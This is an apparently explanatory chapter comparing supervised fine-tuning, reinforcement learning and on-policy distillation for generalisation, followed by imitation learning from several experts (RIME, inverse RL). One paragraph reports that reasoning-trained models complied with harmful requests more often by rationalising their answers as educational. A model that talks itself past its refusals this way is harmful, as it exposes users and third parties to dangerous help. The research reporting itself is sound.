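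Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a short round of SFT, then continued with either PPO or more SFT, using the same amount of computing for each. During RL on the card game, a program checked each formula and the model had up to five attempts. A correct formula earned 5 points, and a wrong one lost between 1 and 3. The table shows the scores after each change.

| Task | Training → test | Before further training | After more SFT | After RL |
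|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards 10 → 11, 12, 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Face cards 10 → 11, 12, 13 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Compass directions → turns | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Compass directions → turns | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | Black suits → red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | New York → cities worldwide | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

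The scores for the change from compass directions to turns count single steps, so they make performance look better than it is on whole routes. If errors are independent, a model that gets 91.8% of steps right completes fewer than half of ten-step routes without a mistake. The last row covers only 18 routes. SFT's score there falls by only one route, from three to two, but RL's rise to 14 is hard to explain by chance.

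With the new rules, most of the gap between the two methods came from SFT getting worse. In the text version of the navigation task, RL gained only 11 points while SFT lost 79.5, which left RL 90.5 points ahead. In the card game, RL solved only 15% of the hands under the new rule. With the visual changes, however, most of the gap came from RL's gains.

Practice at recovering from their own errors partly explains why RL helped the robots in the previous section, but it is unlikely to explain the navigation result. The reward depends on whether each action is correct at that point on the route, and the model moves on only after a correct action, so it practises in much the same places that the demonstrations cover.

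In the card game, RL improved performance under the new rule more when the model could try again. With the same amount of computing, RL raised success under that rule by 0.5 points with one attempt per hand and by 6 points with ten. The SFT demonstrations contained only correct first attempts, which might have put SFT at a disadvantage, so Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on recordings that included mistakes and the checking program's replies. Performance under the new rule still got worse.

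### Why RL needed some copying first

Every attempt to train the original Llama model on the card game with RL alone failed. The model tended to write long, rambling responses (in one case, a Python program to search for the answer), so the checking program could not find a formula to score. A short round of SFT taught the model the answer format, which gave RL some rewards to learn from.

RL also did not restore generalisation after too much SFT. Chu and colleagues started RL from a navigation model that had trained for so long on compass directions that it got under 1% of steps right when it had to use turns. After RL, the model still answered "northwest" when the prompt allowed only turns. RL had also trained it only on compass directions, so it was never rewarded for following a different rule.

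A model that already answers in the right format may not need SFT first. In *Jigsaw-R1*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models to solve jigsaw puzzles, mostly starting from models that could already follow instructions. RL again generalised better than SFT, but training with SFT first could make RL less effective.

### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

In Chu and colleagues' rule experiments, every training prompt stated the same rule, so a model could ignore the rule and still fit the demonstrations perfectly. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested whether this was why SFT failed. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The Sokoban demonstrations always called the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", but the tests gave them new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

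After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of the puzzles with the original names and none with the new ones. Lin and colleagues then tested it with a prompt that specified numbers but a program that accepted only the original words. The model succeeded 93% of the time, so it could still solve the puzzle but no longer followed the instruction to use numbers.

They tried two changes to the demonstrations. The first varied the prompts, by naming the moves with random words in each Sokoban example and giving the face cards several different values. The second added worked reasoning before each answer. The table shows the success rates of Qwen2.5-7B, with the figures for renamed moves averaged over three sets of names.

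| Training | Sokoban, renamed moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 88% | 9% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 58% | 28% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT, both | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| RL | 67% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

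Varied prompts largely solved the problem of renamed moves. They also helped when the face cards were worth 5, but made almost no difference on Chu and colleagues' test, where the face cards were worth 11, 12 and 13. That test combines a new rule with arithmetic on unfamiliar numbers, and the model needed worked reasoning to do the arithmetic. So fixed prompts explain only part of the original failure.

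The comparison with RL has some weaknesses. Lin and colleagues took the worked reasoning from another model, Qwen3-8B, which they had first trained on each task by RL, and kept only its correct answers, so SFT was copying the results of RL. They also chose the version of each model with the best average over the reported tests, which a developer could not do for an unknown change. With Llama-3.1-8B, RL reached only 43% on the original Sokoban task, so beating it there is weak evidence for SFT. On the card game, where RL worked well for Llama too, SFT with both changes still did better than RL under the new rule (89% against 76%) but worse with five cards (23% against 37%).

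Varying the prompts also requires the developer to know which part of the task might change, as with the extra training on changed scenes in LIBERO-Plus.

### Longer training and better demonstrations

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, studied a wider kind of transfer, from mathematics to other subjects. They trained models on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The solutions included false starts and checks, and they kept only solutions with correct answers.

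During supervised fine-tuning (SFT), performance on other subjects often fell at first and then recovered, so testing a model after only one pass through the training set can make SFT look worse than it is. Ren and colleagues compared one pass through 20,000 examples with eight passes through 2,500, which takes the same amount of training. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 46.8% after the single pass and 59.9% after the eight passes.

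The quality and form of the demonstrations mattered too. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B-Base after SFT on four sets of about 20,000 examples:

| Training data | Maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Maths with long reasoning | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Same problems, final solutions only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
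| Same problems, human solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Countdown is an arithmetic game much like GeneralPoints, in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Training a model to copy Countdown solutions improved its performance in coding and science, so it must have learned something more general than the game, perhaps how to try an approach, check it and go back.

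This also depended on the model's size. With the same maths data, models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less than the one with 14 billion, and a model with 1.7 billion improved little or got worse. The smallest model kept writing long answers, as if it had copied the length of the reasoning but not its substance.

However, more training does not always help. When Lin and colleagues repeated the original set-up, with short answers and a fixed prompt, success under changed instructions usually rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero as training continued. Ren and colleagues also caused a late decline by combining a high learning rate (the size of each update) with 16 passes through the data.

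The habit of persisting with a problem, learned through SFT on the long reasoning, also led models to comply with harmful requests more often. They talked themselves into an answer, for example by calling it educational, in 67% of responses to such requests, compared with 31% after SFT on the final solutions only and 6% before training.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same base model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. But SFT learned from a larger model's demonstrations, while GRPO learned only from the smaller model's own attempts, so the comparison doesn't show which objective is better.

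### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose that RL generalises better because it ignores some of the training data. GRPO generates several answers to each question and calculates each answer's advantage as

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. RL therefore concentrates on questions of medium difficulty, while SFT trains on every example.

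To test this, they sorted training examples by whether a model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. The main task was to name the object in a photograph. For the tests with changed images, they used artistic pictures of the same kinds of object and natural photographs that often mislead image classifiers.

They first trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on equal amounts of easy, medium or hard data. Accuracy on the artistic pictures rose from 57.3% to 59.4% with easy examples and 58.7% with medium ones, but fell to 43.3% with hard ones. They then compared RL with SFT on filtered data. The last column averages four tests, including two in which the model had to locate an object from a description.

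| Training | Ordinary photographs | Artistic pictures | Misleading photographs | Average, four changed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 93.7% | 49.6% | 39.1% | 57.6% |
| GRPO | 90.8% | 51.4% | 43.7% | 59.5% |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2% | 55.8% | 42.5% | 60.4% |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4% | 55.9% | 44.6% | 61.1% |

The paper gives the last average as 62.1%, but the four scores it lists average 61.1%. Filtered SFT still did better than GRPO, and on the photograph task it was about five times as fast, including the time to sort the examples.

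The benefit seems to come from leaving out hard examples rather than concentrating on medium difficulty, since adding easy examples did no harm overall. This differs slightly from the explanation that Lu and colleagues started with. Only 13.5% of the photograph examples were hard, but even a 5% share of hard examples lowered accuracy on the artistic pictures by 3.7 points. Hard examples also produced larger updates to the model.

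RL sometimes beat filtering. When Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model instead of a small added set, GRPO scored 50.6% on the artistic pictures, SFT on medium examples scored 45.0%, and ordinary SFT scored 35.0%. These tests changed the appearance of the images, so they don't show whether filtering would help with a new rule.

### Learning a rule and keeping old skills

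A model can fail a changed test because it never learned to handle the change, or because training damaged an ability it already had. The navigation test measures mostly the second kind of failure, since the model got 80.8% of the turns right before the main training began. Lin and colleagues saw the same thing in Sokoban, where their models usually answered with the new move names early in SFT but lost this ability as training went on.

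Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how well models keep old skills after learning a new task. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry or using software tools, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. Then they tested abilities unrelated to each task, such as general knowledge for Qwen and opening drawers for OpenVLA. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. The old skills hardly changed with RL but declined considerably with SFT.

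What best predicted the forgetting was how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from the original model's. The measure is the *KL divergence*:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of log π₀(a | s) − log π(a | s), over answers a drawn from π₀.

Here π₀ is the original policy and π is the trained one. The divergence is zero if they give every answer the same probability. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas measures of how much the network's weights had changed accounted for at most 58%. In language models, the divergence accounted for 71%.

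The digit experiment also shows why RL might stay closer to the original model. The task was to tell even digits from odd ones, so any even digit counted as a correct answer to an even image. Suppose the original model, shown a 4, answers "4" with a probability of 60%, "8" with 20% and "9" with 20%. RL can remove the wrong answer and keep the others in proportion, which gives 75% for "4" and 25% for "8". Demonstrations that label every even digit "8" are also correct, but they train the model to stop answering "4". The divergence, calculated with the two policies swapped in the formula as in the paper's proof, is 0.22 for the RL solution and 1.61 for the copied one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL ends up at the closest policy that always succeeds.

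If forgetting depends on distance, SFT should cause little forgetting when its demonstrations are close to the model's own outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest set of correct labels in the digit task, and SFT on those labels preserved old skills better than RL did. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model preserved them about as well as RL did.

RL also differs from SFT in learning from wrong answers. To separate this from the effect of using the model's own answers, they compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

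| | Learns from correct answers only | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from another source | SFT: more forgetting | SimPO: more forgetting |
| The model's own current answers | Simplified RL: less forgetting | GRPO: less forgetting |

The difference came from the source of the answers, not from learning from wrong answers. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) dispute that the source generally matters so much. They trained smaller Llama and Qwen models to match larger ones, and separately varied the source of the answers, the direction of the KL divergence being minimised, and the learning rate. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate. The source of the answers mattered much more for KL(π ‖ teacher) than for KL(teacher ‖ π), which worked well with either source.

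These results may be compatible, since a lower learning rate also keeps a model close to where it started. The experiments also differed, as Piskorz and colleagues studied learning from a larger model's probabilities, whereas the SFT in *RL's Razor* copied fixed written answers.

Staying close to the original model seems to matter less for following a new rule. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to SFT for moving away from that model. The penalty improved performance under changed instructions, but by less than varying the prompts did.

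### Copying a teacher on the model's own answers

*On-policy distillation* keeps RL's practice on the model's own answers but replaces the reward with imitation of a stronger model, the teacher. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from an AI company, describes the steps:

1. The learner writes an answer to a question.
2. The teacher reads this answer and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token, given the text before it.
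3. Each token earns log π_teacher − log π_learner.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive score more likely and the others less likely.

If the learner gave a token a probability of 0.6, the token's score is −1.79 when the teacher's probability is 0.1 and +0.41 when it is 0.9. As in DAgger, the teacher provides feedback on situations that the learner's own choices led to. Each token gets its own score, whereas RL normally gives one score for a whole answer.

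This makes learning much faster. Thinking Machines cites results from Qwen's developers on a set of competition maths problems. A small model that scored 55.0% after ordinary SFT reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours of processor time on RL, and 74.4% with 1,800 hours on on-policy distillation. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Unlike distillation, RL can be used where no better model exists to copy.

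On-policy distillation can also restore lost skills. Thinking Machines trained an assistant on a mix of its internal documents and ordinary conversations. The assistant's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. The developers then used the original assistant as the teacher, on prompts unrelated to the company. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

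When Thinking Machines used SFT to train a model on a fixed set of its own answers, the model still got worse at following instructions. A possible reason is that each small batch differs slightly from the model's usual behaviour, so the model drifts with every update and the stored answers soon stop being typical of it. On-policy distillation, in which the learner keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays the same, worked better.

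Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, examined how far the benefit extends. They trained student models on short English maths problems, then tested them on Chinese problems, long problems made by joining several together, and coding. Students approached the teacher's level on all of these when both came from the same base model. When the base models differed, students improved mainly on the kind of problem they had practised, even when the teacher was stronger. Both groups practised on their own answers, so doing that is not enough for broad generalisation.

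The teacher's weaknesses also carried over to the student. One maths teacher was worse at science than its student, and training with this teacher on either maths or science questions lowered the student's science score.

### Which explanations can the experiments separate?

The copying objective cannot be the only reason SFT does poorly under new rules. With the same model and objective, changing the demonstrations raised success on Chu and colleagues' card test from 6% to 89%. RL may still have been needed to produce good enough demonstrations, because the worked reasoning came from an RL-trained model. Repeating the test with reasoning written by people would help settle this.

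The explanations based on hard examples and on distance from the original model are difficult to tell apart. An example counts as hard if the model never gives the correct answer in eight attempts, so copying that answer requires a large change in its behaviour. Removing hard examples should therefore also keep the model closer to the original. Lu and colleagues did not test whether removing them still helps when this distance is held constant.

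The difficulty of the questions hardly mattered in on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues trained one student only on problems that it had failed in all four attempts, and it averaged 41.4% on six maths tests, the same as when it trained on unfiltered problems. The student never had to copy a complete answer that it would not have written itself. This suggests that hard questions do little damage unless the model has to imitate unfamiliar answers, though nobody has compared the two kinds of training on the same task.

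## What is gained by learning from experts in several environments?

A learner trained only on recordings of people driving on dry roads cannot learn from them when to brake on a wet one. The most direct remedy is to record people driving on wet roads too. Recordings from several environments show how the right action changes with the dynamics, which recordings from a single environment cannot. But the experts may act differently in states that the learner cannot tell apart, and a single policy then has to reconcile their actions.

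*Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (Chae, Han and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIME (Robust Imitation learning with Multiple perturbed Environments), a method for learning from experts in several environments. The original tests used small networks and simulated robots. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested RIME on harder changes and tried other ways of combining experts.

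### One expert for each gravity

Chae and colleagues changed the gravity or the robot's mass in four simulated tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. The basic set-up has two environments, with 50% and 150% of normal gravity, and a separate expert for each provides 50 recordings of 1,000 steps. The learner practises in both environments without a reward or any indication of which one it is in. The learner's network receives only the robot's current state and has no memory, so it can't infer the gravity from how the robot has been falling. The learner has to find one policy that works at both gravities and, ideally, at every gravity in between.

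On Hopper, a policy trained by adversarial imitation with one expert in one environment worked only at gravity values very close to the one it had trained with.

### Why pooling the recordings can fail

The simplest way to extend adversarial imitation to several experts is to pool all their recordings, pool all the learner's attempts, and train a single classifier to tell the two pools apart. The learner then tries to match the experts' pooled occupancy measure, which is how often they reach each state and take each action there.

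In a single environment, a policy and its occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state) determine each other, so matching the expert's frequencies recovers the expert's policy. Chae and colleagues argue that this guarantee does not hold with several environments. With N environments, S states and A actions, there are N × S × A separate frequencies, but the pooled frequencies give only S × A equations to determine them.

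This count leaves out the equations that the frequencies satisfy within each environment. One can still recover a single policy from its own pooled frequencies by dividing the frequency of each state–action pair by the frequency of its state. The difficulty with the experts' pool is that it comes from several policies, with no record of which expert acted in which environment.

Suppose a car 50 metres from a stop line must either brake or keep going. The dry-road expert keeps going and the wet-road expert brakes, so their pooled demonstrations contain equal numbers of each action. A learner that picks either action with equal probability on both roads matches the pooled demonstrations exactly for this decision, and no classifier can distinguish its pooled actions from the experts'. But the learner fails to brake in half of its drives on the wet road.

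### Comparing the learner with each expert

RIME compares the learner's actions with each expert's separately. In theory, it minimises the average of

λ₁(s) × D(π, π₁) + … + λ_N(s) × D(π, π_N)

over the states s that the learner reaches in all N environments. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's action probabilities in that state and one expert's. It is zero if they are identical and largest if they have no actions in common. The weights λ add up to 1 and set how closely the learner should follow each expert in each state.

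Calculating this would require knowing what each expert would do in the states the learner visits, as in DAgger, but RIME has only recordings. Chae and colleagues first tried training a copy of the expert to predict those actions. They ran this ten times per task in a single environment. In most runs, the learner either did about as well as the expert or failed completely. The failures happened because the copy predicted actions poorly in states that the recordings did not cover.

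RIME uses the recorded state–action pairs directly. Because the learner and the expert visit different states, each pair should be weighted by how often the learner visits its state, divided by how often the expert does. RIME sets this ratio to 1 everywhere. In tests with two environments, estimating the ratio instead gave almost the same results.

With the exact ratio, a classifier would compare only how the learner and the expert act in a state, so its best output would be 50% wherever they act alike. Approximating the ratio as 1 makes it also compare how often they visit the state, as in ordinary adversarial imitation, so it can tell them apart even where they act identically.

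The practical algorithm repeats four steps:

1. The learner performs the task in every environment.
2. For each environment i and each expert j, a classifier D_ij learns to tell the learner's pairs in environment i from expert j's recordings. Two environments need four classifiers, and three need nine.
3. Each of the learner's pairs receives a penalty equal to the largest value of log(1 − D_ij) over the experts, where D_ij is the estimated probability that the pair came from expert j.
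4. PPO, the RL algorithm from earlier sections, trains the learner to reduce these penalties.

Taking the largest value in step 3 avoids having to choose the weights. It also makes the learner attend to the expert it resembles least. Suppose the learner can choose between two actions:

| | Probability for expert 1 | Probability for expert 2 | Average penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
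| Action X | 50% | 10% | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Action Y | 30% | 30% | −0.36 | −0.36 |

X closely resembles expert 1 but hardly resembles expert 2, while Y resembles both to some extent. A lower penalty is better, so X is preferable if we compare average penalties and Y if we compare the largest ones.

Such a compromise can work when the action is a motor force and a value between the experts' forces keeps the robot upright in both environments. It does not help with the choice between braking and keeping going, where the learner would still pick at random.

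### Results between the sampled gravities

Chae and colleagues trained each method at 50% and 150% gravity and tested it at 21 gravity levels across that range. The table shows the mean return over these tests, with the lowest return in brackets.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RIME | 2,887 (2,332) | 4,577 (4,261) | 4,269 (3,712) | 4,402 (3,910) |
| OMME | 2,020 (1,354) | 4,467 (3,869) | 3,854 (3,353) | 3,788 (2,715) |
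| Adversarial imitation, pooled | 1,798 (959) | 3,287 (1,257) | 3,689 (2,998) | 3,614 (2,857) |
| Adversarial imitation, each expert in its own environment | 1,616 (845) | 3,210 (1,289) | 3,572 (2,673) | 3,314 (2,317) |
| Behavioural cloning, all recordings | 1,130 (649) | 971 (313) | 1,300 (−18) | 2,334 (1,989) |

RIME had the highest mean and minimum on every task. On Hopper, its mean was about four fifths of what the two experts scored in their own environments (3,717 and 3,620). On Ant, its mean was higher than either expert's score.

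OMME is the most informative baseline because it differs from RIME only in step 3. It averages each expert's penalties over all the learner's states in an environment, then picks the expert with the largest average, so it uses only one expert at a time. If a hopping robot differs too much from expert 1 at take-off and from expert 2 on landing, OMME corrects only the larger difference, while RIME can correct both. The gap between the two methods was large on Hopper but small on Walker2d, at least on average.

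Imitating each expert only in its own environment had the lowest mean of the adversarial methods on every task. A policy cannot imitate a different expert in each environment if it cannot tell the environments apart. RIME also compares the learner's behaviour at 50% gravity with the expert from 150%. This may push the learner towards movements that work at both gravities, and so at those in between.

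RIME also worked when gravity and mass both changed. It learned from four Hopper experts, one for each combination of 50% or 150% gravity and 50% or 150% mass. Its mean return over 36 combinations within that range was 3,043, compared with 1,636 for pooled adversarial imitation and 500 for cloning.

The method often needed far fewer recordings than the main tests provided. With 5 recordings per expert instead of 50, the mean return fell from 2,887 to 2,323 on Hopper but did not fall on Ant. Removing the actions from the recordings made little difference on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but without them every method failed to learn on Ant.

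### When another expert makes cloning worse

A third expert, at normal gravity, affected the methods very differently. The table shows the mean returns with two experts and then with three.

| Task | RIME | Adversarial imitation, pooled | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,887 → 3,164 | 1,798 → 2,905 | 1,130 → 799 |
| Walker2d | 4,577 → 5,197 | 3,287 → 4,550 | 971 → 792 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,269 → 5,013 | 3,689 → 4,746 | 1,300 → 1,622 |
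| Ant | 4,402 → 4,291 | 3,614 → 3,882 | 2,334 → 2,189 |

On Hopper, pooled adversarial imitation improved enough to cut RIME's lead from about 1,090 points to 260, and the two methods' lowest returns were almost equal. RIME's special treatment of the experts therefore matters most when the sampled environments are few and far apart.

Cloning got worse on three of the four tasks, even though it had 50% more recordings. Chae and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason, inferred from how cloning works, is that the experts take conflicting actions in the same state. A network that cannot observe the gravity then learns something like the average of their actions, which may not suit any of the environments. Cloning improved on HalfCheetah, so extra experts do not always have this effect.

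Averaging experts' corrections can make errors worse, as in the pair of systems that Simchowitz and colleagues constructed for their proof. Each expert's correction removes a sideways error in its own system, but the average of the two makes the error grow in both.

*Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of imitation without recorded actions, points out that a robot whose motors differ from a person's muscles may have no action that leads to the same next state as the person's movement. According to the survey, Cao and Sadigh address this by training a model to recognise infeasible movements and leaving out those demonstrations.

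### How much do the experts contribute?

RIME's learner practises for ten million steps in the changed environments, so its robustness could come from the practice as much as from the experts. To test the experts' contribution, Chae and colleagues gave a learner recordings of three experts, at 50%, 100% and 150% gravity, but let it practise only at normal gravity. It was more robust than a learner with one expert but still failed when gravity moved away from normal, so having several experts was not enough without practice in several environments.

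The opposite test would combine one expert with practice in all the environments. An earlier method, ADAIL, does this in many simulated environments, on the assumption that nobody can collect demonstrations in each. Chae and colleagues did not compare RIME with ADAIL, so it remains unclear how much the additional experts help.

A study of a walking robot separates the two stages better. In *Parkour in the wild*, Rudin, He and colleagues (2025) used RL to train nine experts, each on one kind of terrain, such as rock piles, narrow beams or stepping stones. They then used DAgger in simulation to combine the experts into a single policy, with each expert supplying the correct actions on its own terrain. Finally, they trained this policy further with RL on the nine terrains, an obstacle course and 3D scans of rubble at rescue training sites.

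| Terrain | Best expert | Nine experts combined | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine original terrains, average | 96.0% (each on its own terrain) | 85.8% | 99.1% |
| New scans of rubble | 44.8% | 14.9% | 94.9% |
| Arranged rocks | 67.7% | 62.9% | 93.2% |
| A gap followed by a climb | 0% | 10.2% | 82.0% |
| A climb down onto stepping stones | 17.8% | 11.3% | 54.4% |

The robot never trained on the last four terrains. On the new scans, the policy that had copied nine experts did worse than the rock-pile expert alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because the experts had an accurate map of the ground and the combined policy had only depth cameras. Still, copying nine experts clearly did not produce a policy that generalizes well. The rise from 14.9% to 94.9% also doesn't measure the effect of RL by itself, since the RL stage included other scans of the same kind.

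The combined policy's results also support the idea that conflicting experts make a policy less reliable. It succeeded much less often on terrains that were easy to confuse, such as tables to crawl under and boxes to climb. A thin wall and a box look the same in the camera images until the robot starts climbing, so the policy sometimes blended the movements for both.

The experts were still useful as a starting point, because RL from scratch solved some terrains but made no progress on others. When Rudin and colleagues trained separately for the climb down onto stepping stones, RL from scratch found no solution, while RL starting from the combined policy made some progress. Starting from the policy that had already been trained with RL worked best and raised success on that terrain from 54.4% to 92.4%.

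RL also corrected a behavior the learner had copied from the climbing expert. The expert walks right up to a box before climbing it, which works because it has a complete map. The learner's cameras can't see the top of the box from that close, and after RL the robot stopped further away.

### What several experts reveal about the goal

Several experts can also help us work out the goal they share. As the section on combining RL with imitation explained, many rewards fit one expert's behaviour equally well. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows when experts with the same reward but different dynamics are enough to identify that reward.

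They assume that each expert maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness, with weight λ. If such an expert follows the policy π, then for any function v of the state, this reward explains its behaviour perfectly:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the next states).

One expert therefore determines the reward only up to one free number for each state. The average in the last term depends on the dynamics, so an expert in a different environment gives a different equation for the same reward.

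Suppose, for example, that λ is 1 and a driver on a dry road brakes 73% of the time and coasts 27% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is about 1, so braking is worth 1 point more than coasting, either because the driver likes braking for its own sake or because the driver prefers where it leads. Now suppose the same driver is on ice so smooth that braking and coasting take the car to the same place. If the driver brakes half the time there, braking has no value in itself, and the preference on the dry road must come from where the car ends up.

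With S states and A actions, two experts give S × A equations with 2S unknowns, because each expert has its own v. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is known up to a constant if and only if the matrix of these equations has rank 2S − 1, which leaves one number undetermined. The constant does not matter, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change which policy is best. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required.

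A second expert adds information only if its dynamics or discount factor differ from the first expert's in a relevant way. If both are the same, the second half of the matrix repeats the first. Different discount factors can be enough even in the same environment, because an expert who cares less about the future reveals more about the immediate reward.

We cannot fully identify the reward, however many experts we observe, if part of the state changes regardless of what they do, as the weather does. For example, adding a bonus for sunny days to the reward would not change how anyone drives, because driving does not affect the weather. This kind of uncertainty is harmless, since it does not affect the best policy in a new environment either.

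Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition for transfer. A reward learned from experts in two environments transfers to a third if an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a grid where wind pushes the learner around, they could never identify the reward fully, but the reward learned from four experts with different wind patterns was good enough to train an optimal policy for any other pattern.

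These results assume an ideal case in which each expert's policy is fully known, and the experiments used small problems with known or accurately estimated dynamics. Small errors in the estimated dynamics can make the rank misleading, so the paper also gives a stricter test that allows for these errors.

### Changes outside the sampled range

Chae and colleagues' main results are for gravities and masses between the training values, so they show interpolation more than robustness to unfamiliar dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tested RIME on a different kind of dynamics.

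The experiments used random problems with 20 states and five actions. Each training set contained ten environments, in which taking an action in a given state always led to the same next state. In the 1,000 test environments, the outcome was random, so the same action could lead to several states. Every method had 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss in any test environment, multiplied by 100. In the "even" training sets, all pairs of environments differed by similar amounts, while in the "uneven" ones, some environments were much more isolated than others.

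| Method | Even set | Uneven set |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning, environments chosen for their information | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learning, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learning, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| RIME | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With the even sets, RIME's worst loss was a third that of a policy cloned from a single environment, but with the uneven sets it did worse than the clone. The uneven sets were also much more varied overall, by the paper's measure of how differently two environments constrain the reward. Perhaps their experts conflicted too much for any compromise to work. RIME's focus on the expert it resembles least could make this worse, because one isolated environment can then have as much influence as the other nine together.

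Reward learning did best, but it had the important advantage of calculating a new policy for each test environment from that environment's dynamics, whereas RIME and cloning each had to use one policy everywhere. A car that meets unexpected ice can't do this. Reward learning from a single environment was slightly worse than cloning in the even sets and clearly worse in the uneven ones, so most of its benefit depended on having several environments.

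### Choosing where to record the experts

The first two rows of the table differ only in which environments the expert demonstrated in. Villin and colleagues' method estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain and would affect behaviour in the available environments. It then requests the next demonstration in the environment where it would reveal the most about those parts. In a test with 100 mazes, the method needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 demonstrations taken from each maze in turn.

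The method often chose mazes with no open route to any goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can reach. The reasoning is the same as for the driver on smooth ice, and it means that a demonstration can be useful even if it is unsuccessful.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the available environments eventually shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments there are to choose from. In a new environment, some error can remain however many demonstrations are given if the best policy there depends on something about the reward that none of the available environments reveals. The method has so far worked only on small problems where a computer can calculate the best policy exactly.

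The variety of environments also matters more than the number of demonstrations in ordinary robot imitation. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a policy's shortfall from a perfect score in new environments roughly follows a power law, β × X^α, where X is the number of training environments. If α were −0.5, for example, four times as many environments would halve the shortfall. Adding demonstrations in the same environments improved performance quickly at first and then hardly at all.

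Whether a developer can obtain this variety depends on the task. Agrawal and colleagues consider it expensive and often infeasible to collect data from many dynamics, so their worst-case training uses only one environment. Villin and colleagues have in mind settings where the environment is easy to change and the expert's time is the main cost, such as a laboratory that can vary an object's weight or friction, or a driving simulator that can vary the road.

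## What happens when experts disagree or differ in skill?

People who perform the same task in the same environment can still act differently. Suppose a box has fallen onto a road. Half the drivers in the recordings steer 10 degrees to the left to pass it, the other half steer 10 degrees to the right, and all of them get past. A policy that outputs a single steering angle and trains on the squared error learns to drive into the box:

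| Predicted angle | Squared error, drivers who went left | Squared error, drivers who went right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° left | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| Straight ahead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10° right | 400 | 0 | 200 |

The squared error is smallest at the mean, even if no expert chose it. If 70% of the drivers go left, the mean is 4 degrees to the left, and a car steering at that angle may still hit the box. More recordings only make the estimate of the mean more accurate.

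Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, point out that a policy that outputs a single bell curve has the same problem. The problem can also occur in RL. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a learner that starts midway between several goals and earns a reward for reaching any of them. The learner hardly moved when its policy was a single bell curve, but with a diffusion policy it headed for different goals in different attempts.

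### Policies with more than one answer

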